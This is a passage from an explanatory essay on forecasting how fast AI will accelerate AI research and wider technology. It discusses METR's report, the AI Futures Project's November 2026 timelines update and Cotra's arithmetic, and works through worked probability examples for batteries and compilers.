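The argument is strongest for technology that needs factories, regulators and customers. It is weaker for mathematics, where a proof exists as soon as a model has written it, and for AI laboratories, whose staff can use a new model the day it finishes training. Narayanan and Kapoor could also be right about diffusion and MacAskill and Moorhouse right about invention, in which case a century's worth of inventions might arrive in ten years but take another forty to reach most people.

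But Narayanan also doubts that research will speed up as much as others expect. In a September 2026 comment on Anthropic's automation index, he pointed out that many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster and still need engineers. He predicts that even complete automation of well-defined tasks would not suddenly change most intellectual jobs, because people would still do the work that falls between those tasks and can't be specified in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor question in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) whether producing papers faster speeds up science at all. For decades, individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress, by most measures, has slowed.

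If METR's estimate is correct, AI has already sped up the improvement of Anthropic's models as well as its programming, which counts against applying the software precedent to AI research. The estimate is not direct evidence about diffusion.

### What changed in November 2026

The largest published revision came five days after METR's report, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote for the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, though neither forecast is about laboratories or factories.

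Their methods extend different trends until they reach the superhuman researcher:

| What they extend or model | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste" (choosing good experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The growing gain in research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
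| The group's own model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of these methods use data from Anthropic, and METR's report influenced the group more than any other source.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why merely doubling the pace of AI progress might matter. If better software and more computing power had each supplied half of past progress, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If computing power for experiments matters as much as researchers' labour, that would take nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates about ten times as much, because ideas get harder to find, and says that simply extending the trend would give superintelligence within a year.

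By the same reasoning, doubling the pace of overall progress again, to four times what it used to be, would require software to improve seven times as fast, which takes 49 times the labour. AI would have to multiply researchers' output about fivefold again. Anthropic's informal staff polls are weak evidence that this isn't absurd.

Others changed their forecasts less. Zvi, who writes the newsletter thezvi, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI's abilities to improve much faster within a year or two. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves, doubt the report's rigour and question whether spending on computers explains Anthropic's progress.

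The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts before. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A few months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed the group's dates in August. Good forecasters should change their minds, but changes of several years within twelve months suggest that any single date deserves a wide margin of error.

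One report may not be enough to make an unlikely speed-up probable. As of August, even the most aggressive model from Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7 times by November. They now infer a speed-up of that size from METR's findings. Suppose, for illustration, that METR would report these findings in 80 per cent of cases where such a speed-up was real and in 10 per cent of cases where it wasn't. In 1,000 cases with a 4 per cent starting chance, the speed-up would be real in 40, and METR would report the findings in 32 of them. It would also report them in 96 of the other 960. The speed-up would therefore be real in only 32 of the 128 cases with such a report, or 25 per cent.

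Someone who started at 30 per cent would end at 77. So to be confident after the report, a forecaster has to either trust METR very much or decide that 4 per cent was too low a starting point. A higher starting point seems reasonable, since Anthropic had already published signs of acceleration. But the reactions of Cotra, Christiano and the AI Futures Project should not count as further confirmation, because they were all responding to the same report.

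### A worked forecast

A forecaster might ask whether AI research will, by the end of 2035, make the energy stored per kilogram in commercial battery cells increase at least three times as fast as it did from 2015 to 2025. The forecaster could divide this question into steps. All the percentages here are illustrative.

- AI labour becomes plentiful by 2030, so that copies of a model can do the thinking of a hundred times as many battery researchers as there are today: 60 per cent.
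- Bottlenecks such as slow tests still leave at least a threefold speed-up in the laboratory: 40 per cent.
- The better cells reach mass production by the end of 2035: 50 per cent.

Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 12 per cent. The chance of getting past the bottlenecks is the most uncertain of the three, so the table shows the forecast for different values of it. It also includes an equivalent forecast for compilers, which are quick to test and easy to distribute.

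| Field | AI labour plentiful | Large speed-up despite bottlenecks | Reaches the field in time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries, pessimistic | 60% | 10% | 50% | 3% |
| Batteries, central | 60% | 40% | 50% | 12% |
| Batteries, optimistic | 60% | 80% | 50% | 24% |
| Compilers, pessimistic | 60% | 40% | 90% | 22% |
| Compilers, central | 60% | 70% | 90% | 38% |
| Compilers, optimistic | 60% | 90% | 90% | 49% |

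Multiplying the percentages is correct only if the steps are independent, or if each percentage already assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People often forget this when they estimate each step separately. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very good at both replacing experiments and running factories, or poor at both.

| | AI labour plentiful | Large speed-up | Reaches batteries in time | All three |
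|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces physical work well | 90% | 70% | 80% | 50.4% |
| AI replaces it poorly | 30% | 10% | 20% | 0.6% |
| Average | 60% | 40% | 50% | 25.5% |

Each step has the same average probability as before, but the chance of all three is 25.5 per cent instead of 12. If AI labour does become plentiful, we are probably in the favourable world, so the later steps are more likely too. The error from treating steps as independent grows as more are added. Multiplying ten steps at 80 per cent each gives 11 per cent, which is too low if one underlying fact decides most of them.

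Dependence can also lower the result. Very rapid AI progress in 2027 might persuade governments to halt it, which would delay every later development. Lifland and colleagues set this possibility aside, so their percentages are too high as forecasts of what will actually happen. Suppose the chance of plentiful AI labour by 2030 is 60 per cent without a deliberate slowdown and 20 per cent with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 25 per cent. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20, or 50 per cent.

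Batteries could improve faster without one AI system outpacing everyone else who works on them. If there were a one-in-five chance that a single owner's copies would contribute more than all other researchers together, the 25.5 per cent would fall to about 5 per cent. The base rate of past jumps does little to help check such a number, because most of those jumps drew heavily on other people's work.

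### Observations that should change the estimate

| Forecast | Would raise it | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI research | Outside assessors find a similar speed-up at a second laboratory, or Anthropic's next models stay on the steeper trend without unusually large training runs | The trend returns to its old slope, or a laboratory finds that extra AI labour achieves little without extra computing power |
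| Faster software and mathematics | Stockfish gains 100 Elo a year instead of 50, or AI lowers the matrix-multiplication exponent again with a new idea | AI labour grows tenfold while long-running measures of software keep their old slopes |
| Faster technology that needs laboratories and factories | More drugs succeed in trials, or new battery designs reach mass production sooner | AI proposes many more drugs and materials, but no more of them reach customers |

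Releasing METR's redacted evidence would also help, whichever conclusion it supported. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the full report, agrees that the debate most needs more and better concrete evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

A forecaster can work out in advance how much an observation should change a forecast. The forecast for compilers, for example, is 38 per cent. Suppose that Stockfish has a 60 per cent chance of doubling its yearly gain if AI is about to speed up software greatly, and a 10 per cent chance otherwise. If the gain doubles, the compiler forecast should rise to 79 per cent, and if it doesn't, the forecast should fall to 21 per cent.

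A pause in AI development would delay the date at which AI labour becomes plentiful, but it would not be evidence of how much that labour could achieve. The forecaster should therefore change the 60 per cent but not the estimate for bottlenecks.
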